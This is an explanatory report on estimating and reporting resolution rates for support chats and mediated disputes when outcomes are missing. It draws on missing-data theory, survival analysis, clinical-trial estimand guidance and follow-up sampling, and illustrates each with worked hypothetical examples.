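A missing outcome, which exists but wasn't recorded, is easy to confuse with an undefined one, which doesn't exist. The buyer had some opinion about the refund on Friday, and a phone call could have recovered it. But if the buyer sent only three messages, there is no fourth message whose tone a follow-up could recover.

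### Rubin's conditions for missing outcomes

*Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) reports that before the 1970s, researchers usually assumed that data were missing purely by chance. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst can safely ignore why data are missing. Statisticians now distinguish three cases, which *Bernoulli amputation* (2024) defines formally. Some of the labels are newer than Rubin's paper. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) note in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* that he defined "missing at random" but never mentioned "missing completely at random".

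Let Y be 1 if the buyer considers the matter settled and 0 if not. X is everything the log holds about the conversation, and R is 1 if we know Y.

Outcomes are missing completely at random if

P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1)

This means every outcome has the same chance of ending up in the data. It holds if the shop phones every tenth buyer and all of those buyers answer.

Outcomes are missing at random if

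P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X)

Here the chance that an outcome is missing may depend on things in the log, but not on the outcome itself once we account for them. Suppose buyers who chatted on a phone answer the shop's survey half as often as those who used a computer. The condition holds if the log shows which device each buyer used, and satisfied and dissatisfied buyers on the same device answer equally often.

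Outcomes are missing not at random if the chance that an outcome is missing still depends on Y after we account for X. This happens, for example, if buyers who got their refund click "solved" in the chat, buyers who gave up close the window, and nothing else in the log separates the two groups.

### Why anger causes trouble

Anger can make people leave and also make a dispute harder to settle. In a hypothetical group of 100 buyers, half are angry. Eventually, 80% of the calm buyers and 20% of the angry ones settle their disputes. But 20% of the calm buyers and 60% of the angry ones leave before anyone can record the outcome. Within each group, leaving is unrelated to whether the dispute is eventually settled.

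| | Calm | Angry | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Matter settled | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Outcome recorded | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Recorded as settled | 32 | 4 | 36 |

The true resolution rate is 50%, but the recorded rate is 36 out of 60, or 60%. The outcomes are not missing completely at random, because angry buyers leave three times as often as other buyers.

The outcomes are missing at random if the log records who was angry. The recorded rates within the two groups, 80% and 20%, are then correct, and they average to the true 50% because the groups are the same size. If the log doesn't record anger, the outcomes are missing not at random. Of the 50 buyers whose matter was settled, 14 left (28%), compared with 26 of the other 50 (52%), and nothing in the data explains the difference.

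A rough measure of anger only partly solves this. If a tone score flags half of the angry buyers, the same calculation gives 56%, which removes less than half of the error. Real tone scores may miss many angry people, since some stay polite until they leave, as in the broadcast walkouts that Butler studied.

The shop can't check from its log whether it has recorded enough. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* describes Rubin's condition as untestable, because a test would need the missing outcomes. The paper also calls it the weakest simple condition under which an analyst can ignore the process that caused the gaps.

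That result has a misleading name, "ignorability". Seaman and colleagues warn that people may take it as permission to ignore the fact that data are missing. In the example, a shop that has recorded everyone's anger but drops the 40 leavers will still report 60%. The shop doesn't have to model why people left, but it has to use its records of anger.

Statisticians have also disagreed about what "missing at random" covers. Seaman and colleagues describe an exchange about a dataset that happened to be complete. Heitjan said its data were missing at random because Rubin's definition concerns only the gaps that actually occurred. Diggle disagreed because some values had been more likely to go missing than others. If every buyer happens to answer a shop's survey one month, that month's data are safe to analyse, but they don't show that next month's gaps will be harmless.

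### Censoring and the Kaplan–Meier method

An outcome is right-censored when we know only that it lies beyond the last observation. If a chat is still open when the shop compiles its monthly report, the time to resolution is at least as long as the chat has lasted so far.

Kaplan and Meier's *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (1958) described how to use cases whose endings were not observed, without guessing how they ended. Their examples were patients who lose touch with a hospital after an operation and vacuum tubes that somebody breaks during a test. They called the event of interest a "death" and the end of observation a "loss", but said that a death could stand for any event. In *Survival analysis for user disengagement prediction* (2022), for example, the event is a user leaving a question-and-answer site, and the censored users are those who are still there. Castellanos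 and colleagues likewise estimated how long customers would wait in a chat queue.

The method splits time into short periods, calculates the share of open cases that stay open in each period, and multiplies these shares together. People who leave count as open cases until they go, and drop out of the calculation after that.

Take 100 disputes, and count a dispute as resolved when both sides confirm a deal in the chat:

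| | Day one | Day two |
|---|---|---|
| Open at the start | 100 | 40 |
| Resolved | 20 | 20 |
| Exits after the day's resolutions | 40 | 0 |
| Open at the end | 40 | 20 |

On day one, 80 of the 100 disputes stay unresolved, a share of 0.8. On day two, 20 of the remaining 40 do, a share of 0.5. The estimated resolution rate after two days is therefore

1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%

But only 40 of the 100 disputes ended in a deal. The other 20 percentage points come from the people who left. The method assumes they would have resolved their disputes on day two at the same rate as those who stayed, which gives another 20 deals from 40 exits.

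The 40% is the share of disputes that people resolved in the chat within two days, with some of them leaving. The 60% is the share they would have resolved if nobody had left, assuming the leavers would have behaved like the stayers. If only 10% of the leavers would have reached a deal on day two, that second share would be 44%.

An analyst might also drop the 40 exits and report 40 deals out of 60 disputes, or 67%. That rate is too high even if the people who leave are just like those who stay, because it removes people who failed to reach a deal on day one but keeps everyone who succeeded. Kaplan and Meier give an example in which ignoring the losses changed an estimated survival rate from 12.7% to 1.8%, which they called absurd.

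Kaplan and Meier said that their method's assumption that deaths and losses are unrelated "deserves careful scrutiny". They pointed out that nobody can disprove it from the times and the labels "death" and "loss" alone, because a model that makes this assumption will always fit such data. They suggested finding another variable closely linked to why people leave, and making separate estimates for groups in which leaving is closer to chance. In a dispute, that variable might be anger in the opening message.

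The assumption is quite safe for chats that are still open when the report is due, since the due date is unrelated to how close the parties are to a deal. It is much riskier for people who chose to leave. Many statistics packages accept both cases under the same label, so an analyst can easily make the risky assumption without noticing.

### Exit as a competing event

*A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) defines a competing event as one that makes the event of interest impossible. For example, someone who dies of heart disease can't later die of prostate cancer. Similarly, a buyer who leaves a chat for good can't confirm a deal in it.

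Statisticians have long debated whether competing events count as censoring. Young and colleagues say it depends on what the researcher wants to estimate. If we want the share of disputes that people resolve in the chat, an exit is not censoring, because we know that dispute wasn't resolved there. If we want the share that people would resolve if no one exited, each exit is censoring, because we don't know whether that dispute would have been resolved. They call the first quantity the risk "without elimination" of competing events, which is 40% in the example, and the second the risk "under elimination", which is estimated at 60%.

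The choice can affect which of two mediators looks better. Suppose a patient mediator handled the 100 disputes above and a curt one handled another 100. With the curt mediator, 20 disputes again resolved on day one, but 60 people then left instead of 40. Half of the remaining 20 disputes resolved on day two.

| | Patient mediator | Curt mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Exits | 40 | 60 |
| Resolved in the chat | 40% | 30% |
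| Kaplan–Meier, exits as censored | 60% | 60% |

In Young and colleagues' terms, the gap of 10 percentage points is a total effect, which includes any effect the mediator has by driving people away. The gap of zero is a direct effect, which excludes any such effect. The direct effect could help the curt mediator's designers, since it suggests they should work on keeping people in the chat. But a company that reported only the 60% would hide the main difference between the two mediators.

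The resolution rate if nobody had left is also not well defined until someone specifies how exits would be prevented. A shop could pay buyers to stay, or its agent could keep asking them not to go, and the two methods would probably produce different resolution rates. *Understanding the Impact of Competing Events on Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation* (2023) points out that such an intervention may not be feasible.

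*Separable Effects for Causal Inference in the Presence of Competing Events* (2019) offers a way to avoid this problem when a treatment works through separate routes. Suppose the curt mediator's tone drives people away while its proposals help them agree. Its designers could change the tone and keep the proposals, which is far easier than preventing every exit. The approach fails if tone also affects whether people accept a proposal, as it may well do.

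Half of the disputes still open on day two resolve that day with either mediator. Comparing only these disputes doesn't reliably show which mediator is more effective, because by then the mediators have already influenced who is still talking. Young and colleagues warn that such comparisons generally don't measure a treatment's effect, even in a randomised trial.

Sometimes it is enough to report separately whether something happened and how long it took. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026) does this for replies in a social network of AI agents, because few replies and slow replies are different problems. For the patient mediator, a report could state that 40% of disputes ended in a deal, and that half of those deals came on day one, without guessing about the other disputes.

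A silent exit is a competing event only for an outcome that requires the person to be in the chat. It doesn't rule out resolution, because a buyer who leaves may have been satisfied with the last answer or may settle the matter by telephone. If buyers can reopen a chat, the analysis also needs a rule for when an exit becomes final, such as 30 days of silence.

### Outcomes that don't exist

Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, discussed drug trials that measure patients' quality of life after two years, when some have died. One such project had brought him in as a consultant because of attempts to treat the dead patients' scores as missing data. He objected that these scores "are not missing; they are undefined", like the final test results of pupils who have dropped out of school.

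He invented a population to show what goes wrong when researchers compare only the survivors. The last two columns give the average quality of life:

| Type of patient | Share | With the drug | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives either way | 20% | 900 | 700 |
| Survives only with the drug | 40% | 600 | Dead |
| Survives only without the drug | 20% | Dead | 800 |
| Dies either way | 20% | Dead | Dead |

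The drug raises survival from 40% to 60%. It also adds 200 points to the scores of patients who would survive with or without it, the only patients who have a score in both cases. Yet the drug appears to make life worse, because survivors average 700 with it and 750 without it. It keeps alive many patients in poor health, whose scores pull the average down.

For the same reason, a mediator that persuades angry people to stay could look worse than one that drives them away. Giving leavers a toxicity score of zero doesn't fix the comparison. Rubin made the same point about scoring death as zero, which he said "conflates facts with value judgments".

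The fair comparison is among people who would stay with either mediator, but nobody can observe who they are, because each person meets only one. Rubin's best remedy was to collect information before treatment that predicts both survival and later health. In mediation, this could include how angry each person was before the mediator stepped in. Anger measured afterwards is less useful, because the mediator may already have changed it.

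### Five strategies from clinical trials

Drug trials have faced these choices for decades, since patients stop taking their medicine, switch to another one or die. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) writes guidelines that regulators in the United States, Europe and China use. Its *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), known as E9(R1), asks researchers to define the effect they want to measure (the "estimand") before they choose a method. They also have to say how they will treat "intercurrent events", events after the start of treatment that affect what the measurements mean or whether they exist.

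The guideline describes five strategies. Here the treatment is a support agent and the event is a buyer leaving the chat:

| Strategy | What it does with an exit | Question about the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Uses the later outcome anyway | How many buyers consider the matter settled after 30 days, including those who left? |
| Hypothetical | Imagines that it didn't happen | How many would have reached a deal if the system had never cut anyone off? |
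| Composite variable | Makes it part of the outcome | How many reached a deal without walking away? |
| While on treatment | Stops measuring at that point | How angry were buyers' messages until they left? |
| Principal stratum | Uses it to choose whom to study | Among buyers who would stay with either of two agents, which agent settles more disputes? |

Treatment policy is the natural choice for measuring resolution in the buyer's own view, because it doesn't matter whether the buyer was still in the chat when they decided the matter was settled. But it requires contacting the people who left. Without that follow-up, according to ICH, it will often be implausible to assume that people who stopped had the same outcomes as those who continued.

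As with the chatbot trials, the guideline separates leaving the treatment from leaving the study. A buyer who ignores the 30-day call has a missing outcome, even if they stayed in the chat to the end.

A hypothetical strategy needs a scenario that matters to somebody. ICH accepts that it may be useful to ask how patients would have done if an extra medicine had not been available, but it is much more doubtful about asking how patients who stopped treatment because of side effects would have done if they had carried on. In a support chat, it is useful to ask what would have happened if the system hadn't closed the window after ten minutes, because the company can change that rule. Asking what would have happened if the buyer hadn't been fed up is useful only if the company knows how it would prevent the frustration.

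A composite strategy treats the event as informative about the result. For example, a trial may count it as a failure when a patient stops a drug because it is toxic. This could suit a "walk away" button in a negotiation, but it is a poor choice for someone who asks when the shop closes, reads "6 p.m." and leaves. ICH adds that any score for failure should reflect how little the patient benefited. ICH is more willing than Rubin to give death a score, which seems reasonable for a decision that needs a single number, as long as the report includes the score given to an exit and the reason for it.

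Measuring only until the exit is easy because the messages are already in the log, but an agent that makes angry people leave after one message will have few angry messages recorded. ICH therefore says that a report of this kind should usually include when the events (here, exits) happened. Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026) go further in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*. They argue that this strategy is only an instruction for handling data and doesn't define an effect, and that it measures different people at different times.

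They also see no direct use for a principal stratum, because nobody can identify its members in advance. ICH is more open to the idea but says it usually needs strong assumptions. Comparing buyers who happened to stay with one agent to those who happened to stay with the other doesn't avoid the difficulty, as Rubin's example of patients shows.

Hernán and colleagues prefer to start by writing down the trial that would answer the question, including when people are allowed to stop. In their example, a patient who stops because of serious side effects is following the treatment plan if the plan says to stop in that case, but a patient who stops because he dislikes his doctor is not. By the same reasoning, if a mediator's plan is to help a buyer leave after a threat, that exit is part of the mediation and needs no correction.

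### One set of disputes, several correct rates

In a hypothetical follow-up to the 100 disputes with the patient mediator, the company telephones every buyer after 30 days and they all answer. The 40 buyers with a deal are still content. Of the 40 who left, 10 have settled the matter through their bank or directly with the seller. Of the 20 whose disputes were still open, 5 have since settled.

| Who is asking | What they want to know | How to treat an exit | Rate |
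|---|---|---|---|
| A manager planning staff | How many disputes end with a deal in the chat? | As a competing event | 40% |
| A consumer body | How many buyers consider the matter settled after 30 days? | As irrelevant, with follow-up | 55% |
| A designer | How many disputes would resolve in two days if nobody left? | As censored, if leavers resemble stayers | 60% |

All three rates can be correct, but they aren't interchangeable. The consumer body would underestimate satisfaction if it used the manager's 40%. The manager would plan for too many deals if they used the designer's 60%, because some people leave.

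A single report can also treat different kinds of exit differently, as ICH expressly allows. A company might ask what would have happened without its timeouts, count a declared walk-away as a failure to agree, and follow up everyone who left silently. To do this, it has to record, as far as it can, why each conversation ended. ICH gives the example of a patient recorded as "loss to follow-up" who had really stopped because the drug didn't work.

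### Is this too much for a support chat?

Most support chats last a few minutes and concern small sums. A manager who wants to know whether last week was worse than the week before could fairly object that counting refunds doesn't require a guideline written for drug trials. Each extra assumption also gives an analyst another chance to choose a figure that looks good.

For many chats this objection is right. When a chat is resolved in five minutes, the timing rarely matters, so there is little reason to use Kaplan–Meier. If nobody leaves, the method gives the ordinary percentage anyway. ICH doesn't ask for a formal estimand for every exploratory question. It also lets researchers disregard details such as a single missed dose if they wouldn't change what the results mean.

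The effect of the coding rule depends mainly on how many outcomes are uncertain. In the 17 companies that Castellanos and colleagues examined, the share of conversations in which the customer might have left silently ranged from 3% to 70%. Recoding all of these conversations would change the resolution rate by at most three percentage points at the low end, but at the high end the coding rule could largely determine the rate.

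When a company compares two agents, how it codes exits matters even if few customers leave. If one agent loses 3% of its customers and the other 10%, the coding alone could produce a two-point difference in their resolution rates. Coding also matters for a counselling service, where the few people who leave may include those at greatest risk, and for any contract that charges when a customer stops replying.

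Before looking at the data, a company should at least write one sentence defining resolution, such as "We count a refund dispute as resolved if the buyer says so within 30 days, whether or not they left the chat." Under this definition, the company will have to contact some of the people who left.

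## Estimating and reporting resolution when some outcomes are unknown

A company can use its own records to work out the range of possible resolution rates before it contacts any customers. A hypothetical support service, System A, counts a conversation as resolved if the customer considers the matter settled 30 days later. Out of 1,000 customers, 300 confirmed that they had a solution, 200 said that they didn't, and 500 left without saying. For simplicity, this example assumes that nobody in the first two groups changed their mind within the 30 days.

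The company's resolution rate depends on what it does with the 500:

| Treatment of silent exits | Calculation | Resolution rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as resolved | (300 + 500) / 1,000 | 80% |
| Leave them out | 300 / 500 | 60% |
| Count them as failures | 300 / 1,000 | 30% |

### Bounds

The true rate is between 30% and 80%, whatever happened to the silent customers. These limits are 50 percentage points apart because half of the outcomes are unknown. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that the gap always equals the share of missing outcomes.

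The 60% lies between the bounds, but it is right only if silent customers settled their problems as often as the others did. Horowitz and Manski (1995) showed that when people don't answer a survey, any single figure usually depends on an untestable assumption about them, while bounds need no such assumption. But the bounds may be too wide to act on, and a manager can't do much with "between 30% and 80%".

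Recording why an outcome is missing can narrow the range a little. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) discusses a study of HIV in Malawi in which some test results were missing because of careless data collection, which was unrelated to who was infected. Suppose that a storage fault had erased the endings of 100 randomly chosen conversations, and that System A had logged them as silent exits. The company could set those 100 aside and calculate bounds from the other 900, which would be 300/900 and 700/900, or 33% and 78%.

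### Weighting

Suppose that customers rated their distress before the conversation began:

| Distress at the start | Conversations | Outcome known | Known to be resolved | Rate among known outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 | 320 | 240 | 75% |
| High | 600 | 180 | 60 | 33% |

Customers with low distress account for 64% of the known outcomes but only 40% of the conversations, so the 60% figure gives them too much weight. Weighting each group by its real size gives

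0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 33.3% = 50%

An analyst gets the same result by weighting the known outcomes. Each one in the low-distress group counts as 400/320 = 1.25 conversations, and each one in the high-distress group counts as 600/180 = 3.33.

This estimate assumes that within each group, silent customers resolved their problems as often as those who reported an outcome (in Rubin's terms, that outcomes are missing at random given distress). The assumption matters most for the 420 silent customers with high distress. The calculation counts a third of them, or 140, as resolved. If very distressed people tend to leave because they have given up, and only 20% of the 420 resolved their problems, the overall rate would be 44%. If they tend to leave because they are relieved and have nothing to add, and 60% resolved their problems, the overall rate would be 61%.

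Weighting works best with information that predicts both who answers and what their outcome is, so it helps to collect that information at the start. Jackson, Mason and colleagues (2012), in *An exploration of the missing data mechanism*, studied an online trial to help people stop smoking in which 1,036 of 1,758 outcomes (59%) were missing. Older participants were clearly more likely to report an outcome. Among all participants who reported one, 22% had quit.

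Smoking cessation researchers often assume that everyone who doesn't report is still smoking. Jackson and colleagues instead estimated the quit rate among people nobody reached, using the number of phone calls and emails it had taken to reach the others. Their estimates ranged from 14% to 19%. There was only weak evidence that this differed from the 22% among people who answered, but the estimates were much more consistent with the unreached people doing somewhat worse than with all of them still smoking.

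### Following up a random sample

System A's company could contact 100 of the 500 silent customers, chosen at random, after 30 days and ask whether the matter is settled. Suppose 60 answer, and 24 of them (40%) say yes. If 40% of all 500 silent customers would say yes, another 200 conversations were resolved, and the overall rate is (300 + 200) / 1,000 = 50%.

If none of the 40 people who didn't reply had settled the matter, the sample would contain 24 resolved cases out of 100, which scales up to 120 out of 500 and gives an overall rate of 42%. If all 40 had, it would contain 64, which scales up to 320 and gives 62%. Sending 100 messages has therefore narrowed the range from 50 percentage points to 20, without any assumption about how those 40 cases ended.

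The bounds of 42% and 62% don't account for sampling error. Another random sample of 100 would have given slightly different results. Coppock, Gerber and colleagues (2017), in *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes*, give formulas that include this error. For System A, they produce a 95% interval from about 38% to 66%.

Contacting more people would reduce the sampling error but not the 20-point gap between the bounds. If the company wrote to all 500 and 60% answered, 200 of the 1,000 outcomes would still be unknown. Persuading 20 more of the original 100 to answer would halve the gap to 10 points. In a simulation by Coppock and colleagues, a sample 100 times as large left the gap between the bounds unchanged.

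Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed this kind of follow-up for postal surveys in 1946. Questionnaires were cheap, but many people ignored them. Interviewers could get answers from those people in person, at a much higher cost per answer. In *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys* (reprinted in 2004), Hansen and Hurwitz worked out how many questionnaires to send and how many non-respondents to visit to reach a required precision at the lowest cost. They assumed that everyone the interviewers visited would answer. Coppock and colleagues dropped that assumption and calculated bounds to account for people who still don't answer.

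Statisticians still use the method. The Canadian Social Survey twice limited its follow-up phone calls to a random sample of the people who hadn't responded (Mather, Boulet and Brennan, 2024, *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys*).

Follow-up also depends on what Coppock and colleagues call outcome stability, the assumption that people would have given the same answer in the first round. This can fail if customers are more polite on the phone than in a chat, if the company pays for answers and people feel they should say something nice, or if the two rounds take place at different times. System A's company would have the timing problem if it compared what 500 people said during the chat with what 60 people said a month later. Some customers who wrote "that fixed it" will have found the next day that it hadn't, and some who complained will have eventually got their refund.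 A careful company would therefore also contact a few people who said the problem was fixed and a few who complained.

### What clinics found when they traced missing patients

HIV clinics in Africa have used this design on patients who stopped coming without saying why. *Retention in Care and Connection to Care among HIV-Infected Patients* (Geng, Glidden and colleagues, 2011) describes a clinic in rural Uganda that had started 3,628 people on treatment and lost contact with 829 of them. A staff member looked for 128 of the 829 and found out whether 111 of them were alive. Of the 48 patients the staff member interviewed in person, 35 were getting treatment elsewhere.

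If the clinic had counted every lost patient as out of care, it would have concluded that 60% of its patients were still in treatment after three years. With the follow-up data, the estimate was between 76% and 85%. Patients who lived far away were more likely to have found another clinic, so many of these exits were probably sensible decisions to avoid a long journey.

*Estimated mortality on HIV treatment* (Holmes, Sikazwe and colleagues, 2018) found the opposite error in a study of 165,464 patients in Zambia, of whom 28,111 had stopped attending. Based only on the deaths the clinics knew about, an estimated 1.9% of patients died within two years. Health workers then tried to trace 2,892 of the missing patients and learned what had happened to three quarters of them. Including these outcomes raised the estimate to 7.0%.

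Neither result gives a rate that a shop could apply to its chats. But the clinics in both countries had the same kind of gap in their records, and it would have misled them in opposite directions.

### When the worse system gets the better score

Suppose the company is considering a replacement, System B. In its 1,000 conversations, 250 customers confirmed a solution, 50 said they still had the problem, and 700 left silently. Of the silent customers, 20%, or 140, had solved their problem, compared with 40% of System A's silent customers.

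| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Silent exits counted as resolved | 80% | 95% |
| Silent exits left out | 60% | 83% |
| Silent exits counted as failures | 30% | 25% |
| True rate | 50% | 39% |

System B does better by 15 points on the first measure and 23 on the second, although it solves fewer problems. Its customers complain less because more of those with unsolved problems leave without saying anything.

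Counting exits as failures, which people sometimes defend as the cautious choice, puts the two systems in the right order here but can greatly understate a system's resolution rate. A hypothetical System C with 280 confirmed solutions, 20 complaints and 700 silent exits would score 28%, just below System A. If 60% of the silent customers got a quick answer and left satisfied, its true rate would be 70%.

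Counting missing people as failures can make a treatment look more effective in a trial, even though the rule is meant to be cautious. Jackson, White and colleagues (2014), in *A general method for handling missing binary outcome data*, reanalysed a trial of group sessions for smokers in which 28% of outcomes were missing in the control group and 18% in the treatment group. When they left out the missing people, the odds of still smoking were 29% lower with treatment. When they counted all missing people as smokers, the odds were 38% lower, because the rule added more smokers to the control group. Neither difference was large enough to rule out chance.

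Even a follow-up may not show which system is better. If the company also contacts 100 of System B's silent customers, and 12 of the 60 who reply have settled the matter, System B's estimated resolution rate is 39%, with bounds of 33% and 61%. That range overlaps System A's, which runs from 42% to 62%. If the people who didn't reply resemble those who did, A is ahead by 11 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 21. To rank the systems without that assumption, the company would need replies from more than about 86% of the people it contacted, even before accounting for sampling error.

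### Varying the assumption

Instead of choosing one assumption about silent customers, an analyst can try many and see when the conclusion changes. This is a sensitivity analysis. If s is the share of silent customers who settled the matter, the two resolution rates are

System A: 30% + 50% × s

System B: 25% + 70% × s

| Assumed share of silent customers with a settled matter | System A | System B |
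|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 25% |
| 20% | 40% | 39% |
| 40% | 50% | 53% |
| 60% | 60% | 67% |
| 100% | 80% | 95% |

If s is the same for both systems, A is better when s is below 25% and B is better when it is above. But s may well differ between them. If 40% of A's silent customers have settled the matter, B is better only if more than 36% of its own have. The company can then ask whether B's rate is likely to be that high, which is easier to judge than the exact rate.

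Jackson and colleagues recommend allowing a different assumption for each group, and the example shows why. An analyst might assume that silent customers have half the odds of success of those who spoke. For System A, where the known odds are 300 to 200, the estimated resolution rate is then a reasonable 51%. For System B, where the known odds are 250 to 50, the estimate is 75%, almost twice the true rate. This seemingly moderate assumption is badly wrong for B because B's dissatisfied customers so rarely say anything.

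After a follow-up, the analyst only has to vary the assumed outcomes of the people who didn't reply. Coppock and colleagues do this with a number δ between 0 and 1, where 0 assumes that the non-repliers resemble the people who replied and 1 assumes the worst or the best about all of them. For System A, the estimated resolution rate is 50% at a δ of 0, 46% to 56% at 0.5, and the full range of 42% to 62% at 1. If the company had promised a client a rate of at least 45%, the promise would hold for any δ up to about 0.6.

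The analyst still has to decide which values are plausible. *A general method for elicitation, imputation, and sensitivity analysis*, which deals with another smoking trial, used experts' estimates of how many non-respondents had quit smoking. A company could ask its support staff for similar estimates before they see the results. Staff may be too optimistic, though, since the therapists in the adolescent depression study often didn't know what dissatisfied patients thought of them.

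### Returns, other channels and renewed conflict

Some silent customers reveal their outcome later by coming back. A return about the same problem is good evidence that the conversation didn't solve it, but Intercom's deduction for returns covers only those made in the same thread.

In *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, a forum user explains how to find customers who phoned or emailed instead. The company exports the conversations its AI agent marked as resolved, along with contacts from its email and phone systems, and matches them by customer. It then counts contacts within 72 hours and within seven days. Somebody has to read a sample of the matches, because a customer who makes contact again may have a new problem.

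The same thread suggests checking promises against billing records, which would show whether the company had paid a promised refund.

Suppose that 45 of System A's 500 silent customers got in touch within a week about the same problem, and that it was still unsolved on day 30. The highest possible resolution rate would fall from 80% to 75.5%. The lowest would stay at 30%, because the fact that the other 455 didn't return doesn't show that their problems were solved. If some of the 45 had solved the problem by phone within the 30 days, the chat would still have failed to resolve it, so the report has to make clear whether it measures resolution by the chat or resolution by any means within 30 days.

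How often this happens probably varies a lot. Another user in the thread, whose company handles about 2,000 conversations a month, found only a handful marked as resolved in which the customer was still struggling. The user thought that in most of those the agent had given a good answer and the customer had ignored or disliked it, but those customers still count as unresolved.

Finding people through other records can also give a selective picture. *Correcting mortality estimates among children and youth on antiretroviral therapy* compared two ways of learning what happened to young HIV patients who had stopped attending. Compared with patients who stayed in care, mortality was higher among those whom health workers had traced and lower among those whom researchers found in a shared health database. The two groups came from different countries, which may explain some of the difference. But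 a database can only match people who appear in it, just as phone records only include customers who still thought it worth calling.

For disputes between people, the closest equivalent is a renewed quarrel about the same matter, but its absence is little evidence of resolution if the two no longer speak. If 40 of 100 pairs never have contact again and 15 of the other 60 quarrel about the old subject, the rate of renewed conflict among pairs still in contact is 25%. Dividing by all 100 would lower the rate to 15% and credit the mediator for every pair that stopped talking.

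### A model's judgement of the transcript

Companies increasingly ask a language model to read each conversation and judge how it went, but the verdict may not measure the customer's outcome. In one test described in *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (2026), a conversation can pass if the agent solved the problem, correctly transferred the customer, or recognised that the request was outside its remit. Like Ada's criteria, this test mostly grades the agent's conduct.

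People seem to agree more readily about conduct than about satisfaction. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), three annotators rated how fairly an agent had treated simulated customers with complaints, and their ratings correlated at 0.77 to 0.83. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), legal experts judged how satisfied the parties to simulated mediations were. Their agreement was 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and language models agreed with them about as well or less (0.23 to 0.36). The two studies used different statistics, so the size of the gap isn't meaningful. But a model can hardly be expected to recover how satisfied a person was when experts reading the same text disagree about it.

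A weak judgement can still be useful if an analyst knows how often it is wrong. The correction works as it did for the classifier that looked for silent exits at the telecommunications company. Suppose that a model labels 80% of System A's confirmed resolutions as "resolved", but also 30% of the conversations in which the customer said the problem remained. If it makes the same errors with silent customers, it should label

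0.8s + 0.3(1 − s)

of them as resolved. If it labels 250 of the 500 that way, s is 40% and the overall resolution rate is again 50%. Taking the 250 labels at face value would have given 55%.

In *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026) generalized this idea to ratings with several levels. On a scale from 1 to 5, a simple verdict usually can't determine the average rating, but it can narrow the bounds. They tested the method on 3,300 Chinese customer-service conversations that people had already rated, using language models to simulate which customers would have left a rating. On average, the bounds were 2.05 points apart without the model's verdicts and 0.23 with them, although the verdicts correlated only 0.29 to 0.39 with the ratings. The best results came from asking the model to act as a neutral auditor and answer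 a factual question about whether the customer had a solution. Asking it to imagine being the customer worked less well.

The method assumes that customers with the same true outcome are equally likely to answer regardless of the model's verdict. Chen and colleagues say that ordinary data can't confirm this, and their check used simulated customers.

For System A, the assumption is probably false. The 300 known successes are ones that customers confirmed in the chat, where the model can read the confirmation. Successes will be harder for the model to recognise when the customer left without a word. If it labels only 60% of these silent successes correctly, it will label 42% of the silent conversations as resolved when the true share is 40%. The correction would then lower that share to 24%, which gives an overall resolution rate of 42%. To reduce this error, the company could hide the customer's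 closing message from the model, or measure the model's errors on the people who answered the follow-up.

### The costs of finding out

A follow-up can reveal things that people wanted to keep private. When the tracker in Uganda couldn't find a patient but a neighbour or relative said the patient was alive, the tracker didn't ask whether the patient was still in HIV treatment, because the question could have disclosed the infection. Geng and colleagues could therefore only give a range for the share of patients still in treatment, from 76% if none of these unlocated patients were in treatment to 85% if all of them were. Protecting the patients' privacy seems worth the nine points of uncertainty.

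Matching customers across email, phone and billing systems also combines personal data that the company may have collected for other purposes. Transcripts can be just as sensitive. Under their privacy agreement with the food-delivery company, Castellanos and colleagues ran language models on their own computers and sent no text to outside services.

People who have left may not want to hear from the company again. The smoking trial allowed at most ten phone calls per person, to avoid harassing them, followed by one email if the calls failed. About two thirds of those who answered by phone did so within three calls, while the last three calls together produced 45 answers. The email went to 1,103 people, and 83 replied.

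Of those 83, 45% had quit smoking, compared with 20% of the people who answered by phone. The email group was small and made up of people the callers hadn't reached, so the gap has several possible explanations. One is that people are more willing to reply to an email when they have good news. A company that follows up only by email, and hears from one customer in thirteen, could easily overestimate its resolution rate.

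Asking whether a dispute is settled may also restart it. A buyer who had nearly forgotten about $60 may become angry when asked. Because the company chose its 100 people at random, it can check for this by comparing them with the 400 it didn't contact. If 5% of the people contacted and 2% of the others reopen their disputes, the message may have caused the difference, though chance could explain it in groups of this size. A reopened dispute isn't always a harm, since the buyer may have had a good claim.

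A mediator should be more careful with two people who have to keep living or working together. Asking each person privately how things are now is less likely to cause trouble than sending both a summary of the old argument. If someone left after a threat, nobody should send a message that the other person might see.

### What to report

A report can show all of this in a few lines. Declared exits are zero here because neither system has a button for leaving. They still need their own row, since a person who announces an exit gives more information than one who disappears.

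| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed resolved | 300 | 250 |
| Voiced as unresolved | 200 | 50 |
| Declared exits | 0 | 0 |
| Silent exits | 500 | 700 |
| Time allowed for the outcome | 30 days | 30 days |
| Bounds from the records | 30% to 80% | 25% to 95% |
| Answers from 100 silent customers | 60 | 60 |
| Bounds after follow-up, before sampling error | 42% to 62% | 33% to 61% |
| Single estimate | 50% | 39% |
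| Assumption behind the estimate | Non-repliers resemble repliers | Non-repliers resemble repliers |

Anyone who disagrees with the assumption can use the counts to try another. A manager who needs one number for a chart can still use the 50%, as long as the assumption appears next to it and doesn't change from month to month.

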